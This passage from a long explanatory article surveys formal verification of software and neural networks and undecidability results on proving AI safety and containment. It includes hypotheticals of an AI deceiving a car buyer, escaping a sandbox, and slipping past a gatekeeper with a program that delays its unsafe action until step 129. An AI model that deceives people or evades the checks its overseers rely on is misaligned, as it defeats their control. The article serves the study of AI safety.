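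Ammann expects that as AI takes over the search for proofs, people will need to trust only the specifications and the assumptions around them. The programme is therefore also working on ways to help people find hidden assumptions and test specifications against difficult cases. Ammann largely concedes that the difficulty has moved from the proofs to the specifications and assumptions, but treats this as a better problem to work on.

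The applications now start with cybersecurity. ARIA is spending £22 million on eight projects, which range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. It also invites proposals for software with machine-checked proofs of its main security properties, under clearly stated assumptions about what an attacker can do. Teams work in eight-week cycles, and a separate group attacks each verified system.

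By late 2026 ARIA was still building and testing the toolkit, and the results it described for physical systems were modest. One team, SAILS, had interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built a library and mathematical models of supply chain processes. The team was working with companies on AI tools based on the library and models. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

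ARIA made the change because of the speed of AI progress and the political outlook, not because it had found that guarantees about the physical world are impossible. But the cancelled grants would have tested such guarantees on systems like power grids, where critics expect the world model to fail. The programme has turned first to software, where engineers can write down much more of the system they want to prove things about.

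## Proofs about real software and trained networks

Several teams have proved things about large programs since the 2000s, and other people have gone looking for bugs in the results.

### What testers found in verified software

seL4 is an operating system kernel, the core program that controls which parts of a computer's memory other programs may use and passes messages between them. In *seL4* (2009), Gerwin Klein and colleagues proved that its C code does only what a formal description of the kernel allows. The kernel therefore never crashes or writes past the end of a buffer, whatever the programs running on it do. Earlier testing had found 16 defects in the code, and the proof effort found another 144. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) puts the work at 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of C.

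The 2009 proof assumed that the compiler, the hardware, the start-up code and about 600 lines of assembly language were correct. For some processors, later work removed the need to assume the compiler was correct by proving that the machine code matches the C code. Another proof showed that programs can't read each other's data when the kernel is configured to keep them apart. That proof leaves out timing, so a program might still learn something from how long an operation takes.

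Suppose the owner of the spending gate runs both the gate and the agent on seL4. If the owner's settings give the agent no access to the gate's memory, the agent can't change the recorded sum *s*, however clever it is. If the owner grants that access by mistake, the kernel will allow it, and the kernel's proof will still be correct.

CompCert is a compiler, a program that translates C into machine code. Its developers proved the main stages of the translation correct. The proofs take eight times as many lines as the compiler, according to Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025). For *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Xuejun Yang and colleagues wrote a tool that generates random C programs. They compiled each program with several compilers and compared the results, because if two compiled versions of the same program give different answers, at least one compiler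 is wrong. Over three years they reported more than 325 bugs, including some in CompCert.

Some of the CompCert bugs were in the front end, which nobody had verified at the time. Another came from a gap in CompCert's model of the PowerPC processor. When a program needed a lot of memory, CompCert could produce an instruction containing the number −44,432. The instruction has only 16 bits for that number, enough for values from −32,768 to 32,767. The model left out this limit, so the proof succeeded despite the bug. In this case the next tool in the chain rejected the instruction, and nobody ended up with a faulty program.

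Yang and colleagues then tested the development version of CompCert for about six years of processor time and found no further errors that made it produce wrong code. They found such errors in the middle stages of every other compiler they tested. CompCert's proof covers those stages.

Pedro Fonseca and colleagues got a similar result in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017). They examined three verified systems that store data across several computers and found 16 bugs, none of them in the verified protocols. Eleven were in the thin layer of unverified code that connects each system to the network and the disk, three were in specifications, and two were in verification tools. One system let a client slip several commands into a single request. Another gave inconsistent results when the network delivered a message twice, which networks sometimes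 do. One of the tools reported success when its prover had crashed.

Bugs like these still turn up. Symbolic Software (2026), a critic of the verification company Cryspen, describes one that made Cryspen's verified cryptographic libraries produce wrong outputs. The bug was in the layer that gives the libraries access to special processor instructions. Symbolic Software calls it misleading to say that the bug was outside the libraries, since their users still got wrong outputs. A week later, in *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, Cryspen's Karthikeyan Bhargavan (2026) wrote that people who document verified code must be precise about its guarantees, and that Cryspen was revising its own documentation to do this. On kirancodes.me, a researcher describes feeding random data to a verified version of the compression library zlib and finding a buffer overflow in the runtime of Lean,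 the proof language whose kernel bugs were described earlier.

In all these cases, the proofs eliminated most errors from the code they covered, so an attacker would do better to study what surrounds that code.

### Turning tests into theorems

For a long time, writing proofs took so much work that only a few important programs were verified. Language models have changed this, because they can write proofs that a person never has to read. If a model makes up a step, the checker rejects the proof and the model tries again. This is why Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, counts proof writing among the best uses of language models.

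In October 2026, Anthropic and the verification company Theorem reported using Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) explains that such proofs used to take experts years, which made them impractical for most projects.

The first difficulty in verifying existing software is that most of it has no specification. The project used existing tests instead. All the libraries are part of OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that fuzzes open-source software, meaning it runs programs on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs to see whether they fail. To fuzz a library, programmers write a short entry point that takes a string of bytes and passes it to the library. For an image library, the entry point might try to decode the bytes as a picture.

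Fuzzing can show that an entry point doesn't fail on the inputs somebody has tried. Claude turned this into a statement that the compiled program exits normally on every input of less than 64 megabytes, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion (a check that a programmer has written into the code). Fuzzing could not establish this, because there are about 1.2 × 10²⁴ different inputs of just ten bytes, and trying them all at a million a second would take about 38 billion years.

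Claude then wrote proofs for 239 entry points, and the kernel of Rocq, a proof system formerly called Coq, checked them. The proofs total 180 million lines (Smith, 2026, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*), and a typical one ran to about 600,000 lines. Anthropic says the work took a few weeks. The total is 900 times the length of the seL4 proof, although much of that difference may be because nobody had to keep Claude's proofs short enough to read.

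When a proof failed because the program had a bug, Claude fixed the program and proved the new version. The bugs listed in РБК-Украина's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*, a Russian-language news report, had survived years of testing. In one, a counter dropped below zero while a library decompressed data, which could make the library write outside its own memory. Another, in an image decoder, appeared only when the file was about 64 megabytes and the computer had more than 2 gigabytes of memory available, a combination that fuzzing would seldom try. A third was in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files.

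The theorems about a "verified library" cover only particular entry points, so a function that no test calls can still have any bug. They also guarantee little about whether the library works as intended. An image decoder that returned a black square for every picture would still satisfy "exits normally". The theorem covers whether the picture has the right dimensions only if a programmer made the original test check them.

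EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes the computer model used in the proofs. Each program runs by itself in a single thread, with a fixed amount of memory, on a RISC-V processor under a simplified model of Linux. Most phones and laptops use other processors, and the proofs don't cover the different machine code a compiler would produce for them. The proofs also don't cover errors that arise when several threads use the same memory at once. Where Claude had to fix a library first, the theorem is about the fixed version and doesn't apply to copies of the old one still in use.

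Anthropic has invited outsiders to check the work. It is publishing the proofs for programs that needed no changes, the specifications it could not prove, and some of the unverified components that the proofs depend on. These components matter most to an outsider because Rocq has already checked the 180 million lines but can't check whether the model of Linux is accurate.

### What people still have to read

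The part of a software proof that needs human attention can be small. Google DeepMind's *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026), published in November, proves security properties of libsignal, the software that encrypts messages in the Signal app. It reports about 6.5 million lines of Lean proof that depend on about 26,000 lines people have to trust, or one trusted line for every 250 lines of proof. The trusted lines define what counts as secure and describe how the processor executes machine code.

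The properties are also much stronger than the absence of crashes. They include forward secrecy, which means that an attacker who breaks into a phone today can't decrypt earlier messages, and post-compromise security, which means that the conversation becomes private again some time after the attacker has gone. Both limit what any attacker could learn, and the proofs connect them to the unmodified code.

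To check that the method could detect a real flaw, the researchers put two previously fixed bugs back into a copy of the code. According to ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026), the system proved the altered code insecure in both cases. This is a useful test of the specification, because one that was too weak could have let the faulty code pass. However, the test covers only two flaws, both already known. UA.News' *Google DeepMind formally verifies part of Signal protocol* notes that the work also covers only parts of the protocol, not the whole app. A flaw in the screen that displays messages could still expose them.

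DeepMind's project took four weeks, and the company has not said what it cost. Inc. Russia describes a smaller project in which a university researcher and her colleagues used an AI tool to verify a Signal protocol in half a day for less than $500. A comparable task had previously taken three specialists five months.

As proofs become easier to produce, it matters more to know what they are about. David Andrews and Chao Zhang had AI agents copy parts of CPython, the program that runs most Python code, into Lean. Their proofs are about the copy, so the agents compared it with the original by running both on tens of thousands of inputs. A second agent then had to approve each function, and 4,071 had passed by 9 November. Andrews and Zhang (2026), in *Formalizing CPython*, report 418 bugs found along the way, about 55 of which can crash Python or corrupt its memory.

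The method is good at finding bugs, but as a guarantee about CPython it is only as strong as the tests that compare the copy with the original. If a function behaves differently from its copy on one input in a billion, fifty thousand random tests have only about a 0.005% chance of finding the difference, and the proof can't reveal it because it is about the copy. The Signal and OSS-Fuzz proofs avoid this weakness because they are about the machine code itself, though they still need a correct description of the processor.

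Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, share Ammann's view that as proofs become easier to produce, the difficulty moves to specifications and models. They work for a company that sells verification, but an experiment at Anthropic supports their view. Researchers gave Claude Mythos 5 old versions of several programs and asked it to find 21 bugs that had since become public. With one method, the model tried to argue informally that the code was correct and looked for places where the argument failed. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* reports that this method found all 21 bugs when the researchers told the model which invariant the code should satisfy, but only 8 when the model had to work out the invariant from the code.

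The same method found more than 100 bugs in the eBPF verifier, a part of Linux that people had relied on for years. The verifier decides whether a program is safe to run inside the operating system, much as a gatekeeper would decide whether an AI system's action is safe.

AI can write specifications too, but then the owner has to read them to know what the proof guarantees. Klein, who led the seL4 proof, and June Andronick, who runs the company Proofcraft with him, warn that automatically written specifications can give developers a false sense of security.

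### Bounding a network's output

A trained network is in one way easier to reason about than an operating system, because its weights and a simple procedure for combining them specify the whole calculation, but that calculation has a great many steps.

Most proofs about networks bound the output for a whole range of inputs at once. A small example shows how. The function relu(*z*) equals *z* when *z* is positive and 0 otherwise, and many networks apply it at every neuron. Take a network with one input and two neurons:

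*f*(*x*) = relu(*x*) − relu(*x* − 0.5), for *x* between 0 and 1.

The simplest method, interval propagation, works out the range of each piece and then combines them:

1. *x* lies in [0, 1], so relu(*x*) lies in [0, 1].
2. *x* − 0.5 lies in [−0.5, 0.5], so relu(*x* − 0.5) lies in [0, 0.5].
3. The difference is smallest when the first piece is 0 and the second is 0.5, and largest when the first is 1 and the second is 0. So *f*(*x*) lies in [−0.5, 1].

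The computed range is correct but loose. For *x* up to 0.5, the second neuron gives 0 and *f*(*x*) = *x*. For larger *x*, *f*(*x*) = *x* − (*x* − 0.5) = 0.5. The true range is [0, 0.5], which is a third as wide. The method lost accuracy in step 3, where it combined a first piece of 0 with a second piece of 0.5. These values can't occur together, because the first occurs only at *x* = 0 and the second only at *x* = 1.

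If the safety property is that the output never goes below −0.1, the network satisfies it, but interval propagation can't prove it. In a network with many layers, the overestimate of the range at each layer carries into the next, and the final range is often too wide to be useful.

Newer verifiers track how each neuron depends on the input and bound relu with one straight line above it and one below. For *z* = *x* − 0.5 between −0.5 and 0.5, relu(*z*) is at most 0.5*x*, the line joining its two end points. So *f*(*x*) is at least *x* − 0.5*x* = 0.5*x*, which is never negative. The line below can be α*z* for any slope α between 0 and 1. With α = 1, *f*(*x*) is at most *x* − (*x* − 0.5) = 0.5, and the two bounds together give the exact range. With α = 0.5 the upper bound is 0.75, and with α = 0 it is 1. The verifier α-CROWN searches for a good slope for each neuron.

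In larger networks even the best slopes usually leave some gap. The verifier can then split the problem into cases, here *x* below 0.5 and *x* above 0.5. Within each case both neurons behave like straight lines, so the calculation is exact. But each neuron that can be either on or off doubles the number of cases. Twenty such neurons give about a million cases, and 300 give about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Verifiers can handle larger networks than this suggests because many neurons stay on or stay off throughout a small range of inputs, and because the verifier stops splitting once the bound is good enough.

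A yearly competition, VNN-COMP, tests these tools. α,β-CROWN, which combines the search for slopes with splitting, won it every year from 2021 to 2024. One long-standing set of problems comes from ACAS Xu, an experimental system that advises aircraft how to avoid collisions. The system uses 45 networks, each with 300 neurons and five inputs, such as the distance to the other aircraft and its speed. One property to check is that the network never advises that there is no conflict when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. Engineers could write this property down because every input has a clear physical meaning.

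The 2022 competition included VGG16, an image classifier with about 138 million parameters (the numbers set during training). For image classifiers, the property checked is usually robustness near one picture *x*₀. Every picture whose pixels each differ from those of *x*₀ by at most a small number ε must get the same label as *x*₀. The tools can't check whether that label is right, because nobody has a formula for "contains a dog".

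Proofs about networks can also rest on an inaccurate model. Many verifiers assume exact arithmetic, but real computers round numbers. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020), Kai Jia and Martin Rinard used this difference to construct images that a network mislabelled, even though a verifier had certified the label for the range containing them. They chose images for which a tiny rounding error was enough to change the label.

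### Using an explanation to shorten a proof

Interval methods treat the network as an arbitrary calculation. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), by Jason Gross and colleagues, instead uses an understanding of how the network works. That understanding comes from mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to find out what algorithm a trained network has learned.

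Gross and colleagues trained small transformers, the type of network behind language models, to pick out the largest number in a list. In the main case, each list has four numbers from 0 to 63. There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, such lists, so a computer can prove the network's exact accuracy by trying them all. A network that reads ordinary text has too many possible inputs to try, so a proof about it has to be much shorter than a list of those inputs.

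The networks turned out to work in two steps. Attention, the part of a transformer that sets how much weight each item gets, puts most of the weight on the largest number. The network then copies the item with the most weight to its output. A simplified calculation with invented figures shows how this shortens the proof. Suppose the largest number always scores at least 5 points more than any other. Attention weights grow exponentially with the score, so each of the other three numbers gets at most e⁻⁵, or about 0.0067, times the weight of the largest. The largest therefore gets at least 98% of the weight, and the others share at most 2%. If copying the largest number puts the correct answer ahead by at least 1 times that number's share, and the others can together reduce this lead by at most 20 times their share, the correct answer still wins by at least about 0.98 − 0.40 = 0.58.

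To prove this, a computer has to check the scores for each of the 2,016 pairs of numbers, and compare the result of copying each of the 64 numbers with 63 wrong answers. It doesn't have to check all 16.8 million lists.

The shortcut makes the calculation less accurate. If the largest number led by only 3 points, it might get only 87% of the weight, and the same calculation would fail to show that the correct answer wins. The network might still be right on every list, because the worst case for the weights and the worst case for the copying may never happen together. Gross and colleagues tried 102 ways of writing the proof on 151 networks. Shorter proofs generally gave weaker guarantees, but among proofs of the same length, those based on a more faithful explanation of the network gave better guarantees.

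The main obstacle was small errors with no pattern. A trained network never implements its algorithm cleanly, and a short proof can't examine each error separately, so it has to assume the worst about all of them. If 32 errors each shift the result by 0.1 in a random direction, they mostly cancel, and the total shift is typically about 0.6. But the proof has to allow for all of them shifting the result the same way, for a total of 3.2. In a deeper network, the allowance made at one layer adds to the uncertainty at the next.

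In *Unifying and Verifying Mechanistic Interpretations* (2024), Wilson Wu and colleagues studied other small networks, trained to combine the elements of a mathematical group. Their proofs ran about three times faster than checking every input and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. Explanations that other researchers had given for similar networks yielded no useful guarantee, which suggests they were incomplete. Researchers can therefore learn from a failed proof that they don't yet understand the network. Gross and Rajashree Agrawal, who also co-wrote the compact-proofs paper, have since worked on the OSS-Fuzz proofs, which cover programs written by people, so the algorithm can be read from the code.

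A guarantee of accuracy is also weaker than a safety property. A network that is right on 99.9% of the 16.8 million lists is wrong on almost 17,000 of them. That may be fine if lists arrive at random, but not if someone who wants the network to fail can choose the list.

### From stable answers to honest ones

Cryptographic proofs that a particular model generated a particular reply already work for networks far larger than VGG16. Anthropic released FlashProve, which produces such proofs, in November 2026. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) says Anthropic tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, a language model with 400 billion parameters. The proof for a request of 1,024 tokens (words or parts of words) takes up 18.78 megabytes, and an ordinary computer can check it in about 20 seconds without a copy of the model. Producing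 the proofs takes about 72 times as much computing per graphics processor as running the model normally.

FlashProve can handle such a large model because it covers only one calculation on one input, not what the model would do with other inputs. It therefore can't show that a reply is safe or true. But it can help with model adequacy, because a regulator who has tested one model can check that a company's customers are getting replies from that model and not from a cheaper or altered one. Anthropic doesn't promise that the paper, the protocol proved in Lean and the running code all match, so someone still has to compare them by hand.

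People who worry about advanced AI want something quite different from robustness, such as a proof that a model never deceives its users. There are several reasons to doubt that better verifiers and faster computers would be enough to get from robustness proofs to proofs of this kind.

A robustness proof covers the neighbourhood of one input. A language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible prompts of 1,000 tokens, and its developers will only ever see a tiny fraction of them. For ACAS Xu, a few ranges of distance, angle and speed cover every dangerous encounter of a given kind, but nobody knows how to describe "all conversations in which the model might have a reason to lie" as a range of inputs.

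Stability also has little to do with honesty. A model that answers "yes" to every question is perfectly stable, but half its answers are false if half the questions should get a "no". An honest model sometimes has to change its answer completely when the input changes slightly, as with "Is this mushroom safe to eat?" and "Is this mushroom unsafe to eat?", which differ by two letters. For images, people can agree that changing each pixel by one shade shouldn't matter, but there is no similar rule for text.

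The hardest problem is that deception depends on what the model takes to be true. Suppose a buyer asks an AI salesman whether a used car has been in an accident, and it says no. If its records show no accident, the answer may be a mistake, but if the model has read records that do show one, the answer is probably a lie. A specification that mentions only inputs and outputs could usefully forbid false statements about the records. To forbid lies in general, it would have to say which numbers inside the network amount to a belief. According to Levine, mathematicians still have to define an AI system's beliefs and goals precisely. He adds that engineers can often follow a model's reasoning only by reading the text it writes while it thinks, and that newer models increasingly reason without writing anything down.

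Researchers could try to define belief by measuring it. Suppose they find a pattern of activity in the network that appears for 98% of the true statements in a test set and for few of the false ones. They could then write a formal property requiring that the model never assert a statement for which the pattern is absent. This property is precise enough that a verifier might prove it for a small enough network. But the claim that the pattern represents what the model believes would still rest on the test set. The network might also store information about the accident somewhere that doesn't affect the pattern, and then the model could satisfy the property and still mislead the buyer.

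Even a good definition would cover only one step. A model acting as an agent generates thousands of tokens, receives the results of its actions and continues, so the verifier has to follow the same enormous calculation repeatedly, with a website or a person supplying part of the input each time. The AI salesman could also mislead the buyer without saying anything false, for example by talking at length about the new tyres and never mentioning the accident.

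## What undecidability rules out and what it leaves open

Faster computers will not remove every obstacle to proving that a system is safe. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no procedure can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. A question like this, which no procedure can answer correctly in every case, is called undecidable. Several papers extend Turing's result to AI, and some conclude that nobody can prove an advanced AI system safe.

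### One attack or every attack

One escape is enough to prove a sandbox unsafe, but no record of safe runs can prove it safe. Kang and Kim express this difference in logical notation. Let *R*(*a*, *w*) mean that program *a* breaks a rule when it runs on *w*, which specifies an input and a number of steps. A computer can always check whether *R*(*a*, *w*) holds by running the program on that input for that many steps.

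- "An exploit exists" is a Σ₁ statement: there is some *w* such that *R*(*a*, *w*).
- "No exploit exists" is a Π₁ statement: for every *w*, *R*(*a*, *w*) is false.

The 1 means that the statement involves one kind of unlimited search, either "there is" or "for every".

The claim that a given sentence has a proof is also Σ₁, with a candidate proof in place of *w*. OpenAI's agents searched for exploits in July 2026, and another OpenAI model produced the proofs that the company published in October. In both searches, a simple check could confirm each success. A failed search for a proof loses a mathematician only time, but a defender who finds no exploit keeps relying on a system that may have one.

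### From halting to safety

No procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether it halts. Given any proposed procedure, a programmer can write a program that applies the procedure to its own code. The program then runs forever if the answer is "halts" and stops if the answer is "runs forever", so the procedure is wrong about this program.

Kang and Kim use a standard argument to carry this result over to safety. Suppose a procedure sorts every program correctly into safe and unsafe. Take any machine *M* and a program *Q* that is known to escape the sandbox, and combine them into a new program:

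1. Simulate *M*, without affecting anything outside the simulation.
2. If *M* halts, run *Q*.

If *M* halts, the new program escapes. If *M* runs forever, the program never reaches step 2 and never escapes. The new program is therefore unsafe exactly when *M* halts, so the sorting procedure would decide halting for every machine. No procedure can do that, so the sorting procedure cannot exist.

The argument assumes that at least one program can break the rule, and that running the simulation beforehand neither breaks the rule nor stops *Q* from breaking it.

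It can be hard to tell what even a short, readable program will do. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, describes a program that checks the even numbers from 4 upwards and opens a safe if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. According to Goldbach's conjecture, no such number exists. Searches up to 4 × 10¹⁸ have found none, but the conjecture is unproved, so nobody knows whether the program will ever open the safe.

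Training an AI on every known exploit does not get around undecidability. Suppose the AI proposes attacks on a program, a checker tries each one, and the search stops after a fixed number of attempts. Any exploit the search reports is real, but Kang and Kim prove that it also reports "none found" for infinitely many unsafe programs. If it missed only finitely many, checking a table of those programs before searching would decide safety for every program, which is impossible because safety is undecidable.

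The proof assumes only that the attack generator is a program that always returns a candidate. A better generator finds more exploits in the same number of attempts, but failing to find one does not prove that a program is safe unless the program belongs to a class for which someone can calculate in advance how many attempts are enough.

### Superintelligence and rulebooks

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) applies the same reduction to an AI far more intelligent than any human. The 2016 preprint assumes that the AI can run any program, takes the state of the world as its input and can take some action that harms people. A program that simulates an arbitrary machine and then takes that action harms people exactly when the machine halts. So no procedure can decide, for every program and input, whether the program will harm people.

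"Superintelligence cannot be contained" concludes that containment is impossible, but it defines containment strictly. A containment strategy has to stop the AI whenever it would do harm and let it act whenever it would not. The theorem doesn't exclude a strategy that stops every harmful action and some harmless ones. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge replied in *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) that the argument does not preclude practical work on the foundations of AI safety.

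Pérez-Acle considers a gatekeeper that reads programs written by an AI and decides which may run. It has one rulebook for permitted programs and one for forbidden programs, and must back every verdict with evidence that a machine can check in finite time. For the rule "never open the safe", the gatekeeper can eventually confirm every violation, but no rulebook lets it confirm every safe program. For "answer every customer", no rulebook lets it confirm every program that complies, and none lets it confirm every program that doesn't. This is a liveness property, so no finite wait proves a violation, and answering a million customers doesn't prove that the program will answer the next one.

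Adding rules to a rulebook never lets it certify every safe program. For any rulebook that certifies only safe programs, a programmer can write a program that searches for a certificate of its own safety and takes an unsafe action only if it finds one. A certificate would make this program unsafe, so the rulebook can't certify it. The program therefore never finds a certificate and never takes the unsafe action, which means it is safe. Such a program is only slightly longer than the code that checks the rulebook's certificates.

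Such programs seem to be rare unless someone writes them on purpose. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs, about 1.6% of which were unsafe. Running each program for eight steps missed 30.2% of the unsafe ones among the longest programs, but running each for 128 steps missed none, whatever the program's length. An AI trying to get past the gatekeeper could still easily write a program that does nothing unsafe until step 129.

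### Systems that rewrite themselves

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, asks whether a safe system stays safe after it modifies itself. A rule Φ turns each system's code into its successor's. If Φ can turn some safe system into an unsafe one, and meets certain technical conditions, no procedure can tell for every system whether the change will preserve its safety status. The proof uses Rice's theorem, a generalisation of Turing's result. By Rice's theorem, no procedure can decide a question about what programs compute unless the answer is the same for all programs.

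Gumbau Mezquita's conclusion that only a system that has stopped changing its behaviour can have a certificate of lasting safety goes further than the theorem. Suppose a system is "safe" if it answers every question, and each successor adds 2 to all its predecessor's answers, unless the predecessor's answer to question 0 was odd, in which case the successor never answers anything. This rule can turn a safe system into an unsafe one, so the theorem applies to it. But if the original system answers every question with 0, its first successor answers every question with 2, the next with 4, and so on. The behaviour changes with every successor, yet a short induction proves that all of them are safe.

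In a related result, *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) proves that a gate that must approve or reject every proposed change can't both accept every improvement and reject every other change. A developer can choose to miss some improvements. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) points out that a gate that accepts a change only with a valid proof of safety never accepts an unsafe one. However, the same is true of a gate that rejects everything, so that preprint also requires the expected number of useful changes accepted to grow without limit.

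### Finite machines and hard problems

Strictly speaking, Turing's theorem doesn't apply to real computers, because it is about machines with unlimited memory. A real computer with *n* bits of memory has at most 2ⁿ states, so in principle someone could check every state it can reach. As Kang and Kim note, this would be a proof rather than a test, because the check is exhaustive.

Nobody can carry out such a check in practice, because even one kilobyte of memory has 2⁸¹⁹² possible states, a number with 2,467 digits. Pérez-Acle proves that no shortcut works for every program. Suppose programs run for at most *T* steps and a checker must determine whether each one will open the safe in that time. One program runs the checker on itself and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts. If the checker finishes in well under *T* steps, its prediction is wrong, so a checker that is always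 right must sometimes take about *T* steps. For programs with *m* bits of memory, this means about 2ᵐ steps in the worst case.

A proof about one program can be much shorter than a check of every possible value. If the spending gate stores the sum *s* in 64 bits, *s* has about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible values, and checking a million per second would take more than 580,000 years. The proof of the gate's invariant covers all of them in three steps.

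Other authors study finite problems directly. Young (2025), in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, reports that a simplified form of "semantic self-verification", in which an AI checks its own output against rules that are open to interpretation, is NP-complete. A proposed solution to an NP-complete problem can be checked quickly, but no known method finds one quickly in every case. *NP-Hard Lower Bound Complexity for Semantic Self-Verification* (2025) gives the proof. It allows only two interpretations for each ambiguity, but a hundred ambiguities still give about 1.3 × 10³⁰ combinations.

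According to the preprint, an AI that responds quickly under complex constitutional rules can't have checked them completely. That is plausible for a large and tangled set of rules. But NP-completeness describes how the difficulty of the hardest cases grows with their size, so a complete check of a particular set of rules may still be fast.

In *The Alignment Trap*, Yao (2025) builds a system from a logical formula so that it does harm on exactly the inputs that make the formula false. The system is perfectly safe only if the formula is true for every input, and nobody knows a fast way to decide this for all formulas. One harmful input would quickly prove the system unsafe, so the difference between proving it unsafe and proving it safe is a finite counterpart of the difference between Σ₁ and Π₁.

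Yao extends the result to systems with a small permitted error rate, as long as that rate is below the smallest non-zero error rate the system can have. If a system has *m* yes-or-no inputs and every combination is equally likely, that smallest rate is 2⁻ᵐ. This is below 10⁻⁹ when *m* is 30 or more, so the theorem does not cover a tolerance of 10⁻⁹ for those systems, although Yao says that this tolerance falls in the hard range for any sufficiently complex system.

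Yao also claims that safe networks occupy zero volume in the space of possible weights, so training would almost never find one. The two-neuron network in the previous section is a counterexample. Its output never goes below 0 and the safety limit is −0.1, so it stays safe if every weight changes slightly. Its safe settings therefore fill a positive volume.

Most of these results have not been peer reviewed, and they cover different classes of systems:

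| Work | Systems covered | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| Kang and Kim | All programs, if at least one can break the rule after a harmless simulation | Preprint |
| Alfonseca and colleagues | AI systems that can run any program, take in the state of the world and harm people | Peer-reviewed journal |
| Pérez-Acle | All programs in a language that can express any computation, judged by their visible behaviour | Preprint |
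| Gumbau Mezquita | AI systems that can perform any computation and rewrite themselves freely | Preprint |
| *The Self-Improvement Problem* | Programs that receive an unlimited supply of machine-generated updates | Preprint |
| Young | AI systems that check their own output against ambiguous rules | Summary in conference proceedings, proof in a preprint |
| Yao | AI systems flexible enough to compute any yes-or-no function of their inputs | Preprint |

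### Programs built to be provable

Undecidability means that no single procedure is right about all programs. For any one program, either a procedure that always prints "safe" or one that always prints "unsafe" gives the right answer, and a proof can show which. Undecidability therefore doesn't imply that a powerful AI can't be proved safe, though people often infer this. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI*, for example, uses Gödel's and Turing's theorems to argue that any sufficiently expressive AI will behave unpredictably.

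Some programs are safe even though their safety can't be proved in the theory that engineers use for their proofs. Suppose a program searches for a contradiction in that theory and does harm only if it finds one. If the theory is consistent, the program is safe, but by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, the program's safety can't be proved in the theory. Engineers can choose not to build such programs.

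They can also remove the reduction's assumption that an unsafe program exists. An agent behind the spending gate may be able to run any computation, and there may be no way to tell whether it will ever stop, but no program it runs can make the gate approve more than 100. Step 2 then has no unsafe program *Q* to use, so the reduction fails, and "safe" is the right answer for every program.

Alfonseca and colleagues argue that verifying restricted classes of programs would not help with superintelligence, because people would want a superintelligence to work on problems such as epidemics and climate change, which require a general programming language and information about the whole world. However, a system that can run any computation cannot necessarily take any action. Their assumption that a harmful action is available may well be true of an AI that can act freely in the world, but it depends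 on what the AI can reach, which computability theory does not establish.

Omohundro responds to the halting problem by arguing that engineers can design their systems to be verifiable, so they don't need a method that verifies all software. He wants untrusted AI systems to supply each program or design with a proof that a trusted system can check with little computation. This check always terminates, even though the search for a proof may not.

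The drawback is that the trusted system rejects safe programs that arrive without a proof. Pérez-Acle shows that a gatekeeper can tolerate these rejections if some checkable list contains every program it has to allow and none that it has to refuse. Linux's eBPF verifier works this way, but its bugs show that the list also has to be implemented correctly.

In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (*Scientific Reports*, 2025), Melo, Máximo and colleagues also recommend building systems from parts already proved to have the desired property. They want every AI system to halt after a limited number of steps. An ordinary neural network does this because it performs a fixed amount of arithmetic for each input. If the input has *L* bits, someone could in principle check all 2ᴸ inputs.

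*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, a 2024 preprint by Melo and colleagues, also proposes a more practical design. A "judge" program checks each output as the system produces it and replaces any it rejects with an acceptable default. This guarantees that the system never releases an output the judge would reject. The guarantee can fail if someone runs the network in a loop as an agent, because the loop may never end and the judge has approved only single outputs. Melo and colleagues therefore suggest a counter that forces the whole agent into a final state. They acknowledge that halting doesn't make a system aligned, and that the main difficulty is writing the judge.

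Halting makes exhaustive checking possible in principle, but a safety proof doesn't require a system to halt. The spending gate's invariant holds even if the gate processes requests forever.

Gumbau Mezquita objects that checking one finite system establishes nothing about the other configurations it might later take. Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 that no procedure can decide, for every logical statement, whether it holds in all finite structures. This again rules out only a general procedure, not proofs of particular statements. The proof about the spending gate, for example, would work for any limit in place of 100, so it covers infinitely many versions of the gate.

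Kang and Kim advise developers to design a system that contains an agent so that its safety is proved before deployment, instead of building it first and looking for a proof afterwards. This is harder with a trained network, because training doesn't build the network from parts with proven properties. In practice, following this advice means proving properties of what surrounds the network.

Harm to other people's systems is even harder to rule out. A program might send ordinary requests to a database and trigger a bug that nobody knows about. To prove that this can't happen, the program's designer would need an accurate model of the database, including the bug.

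## What testing and fitted trends can establish

Developers who can't prove that an AI system is safe usually test it. They run the system many times, count the failures, and estimate from the count how often it will fail in use. Statisticians have proved theorems about how much such a count can establish. The proofs are short and easy to check, but they depend on an assumption about the world.

### How many clean tests it takes

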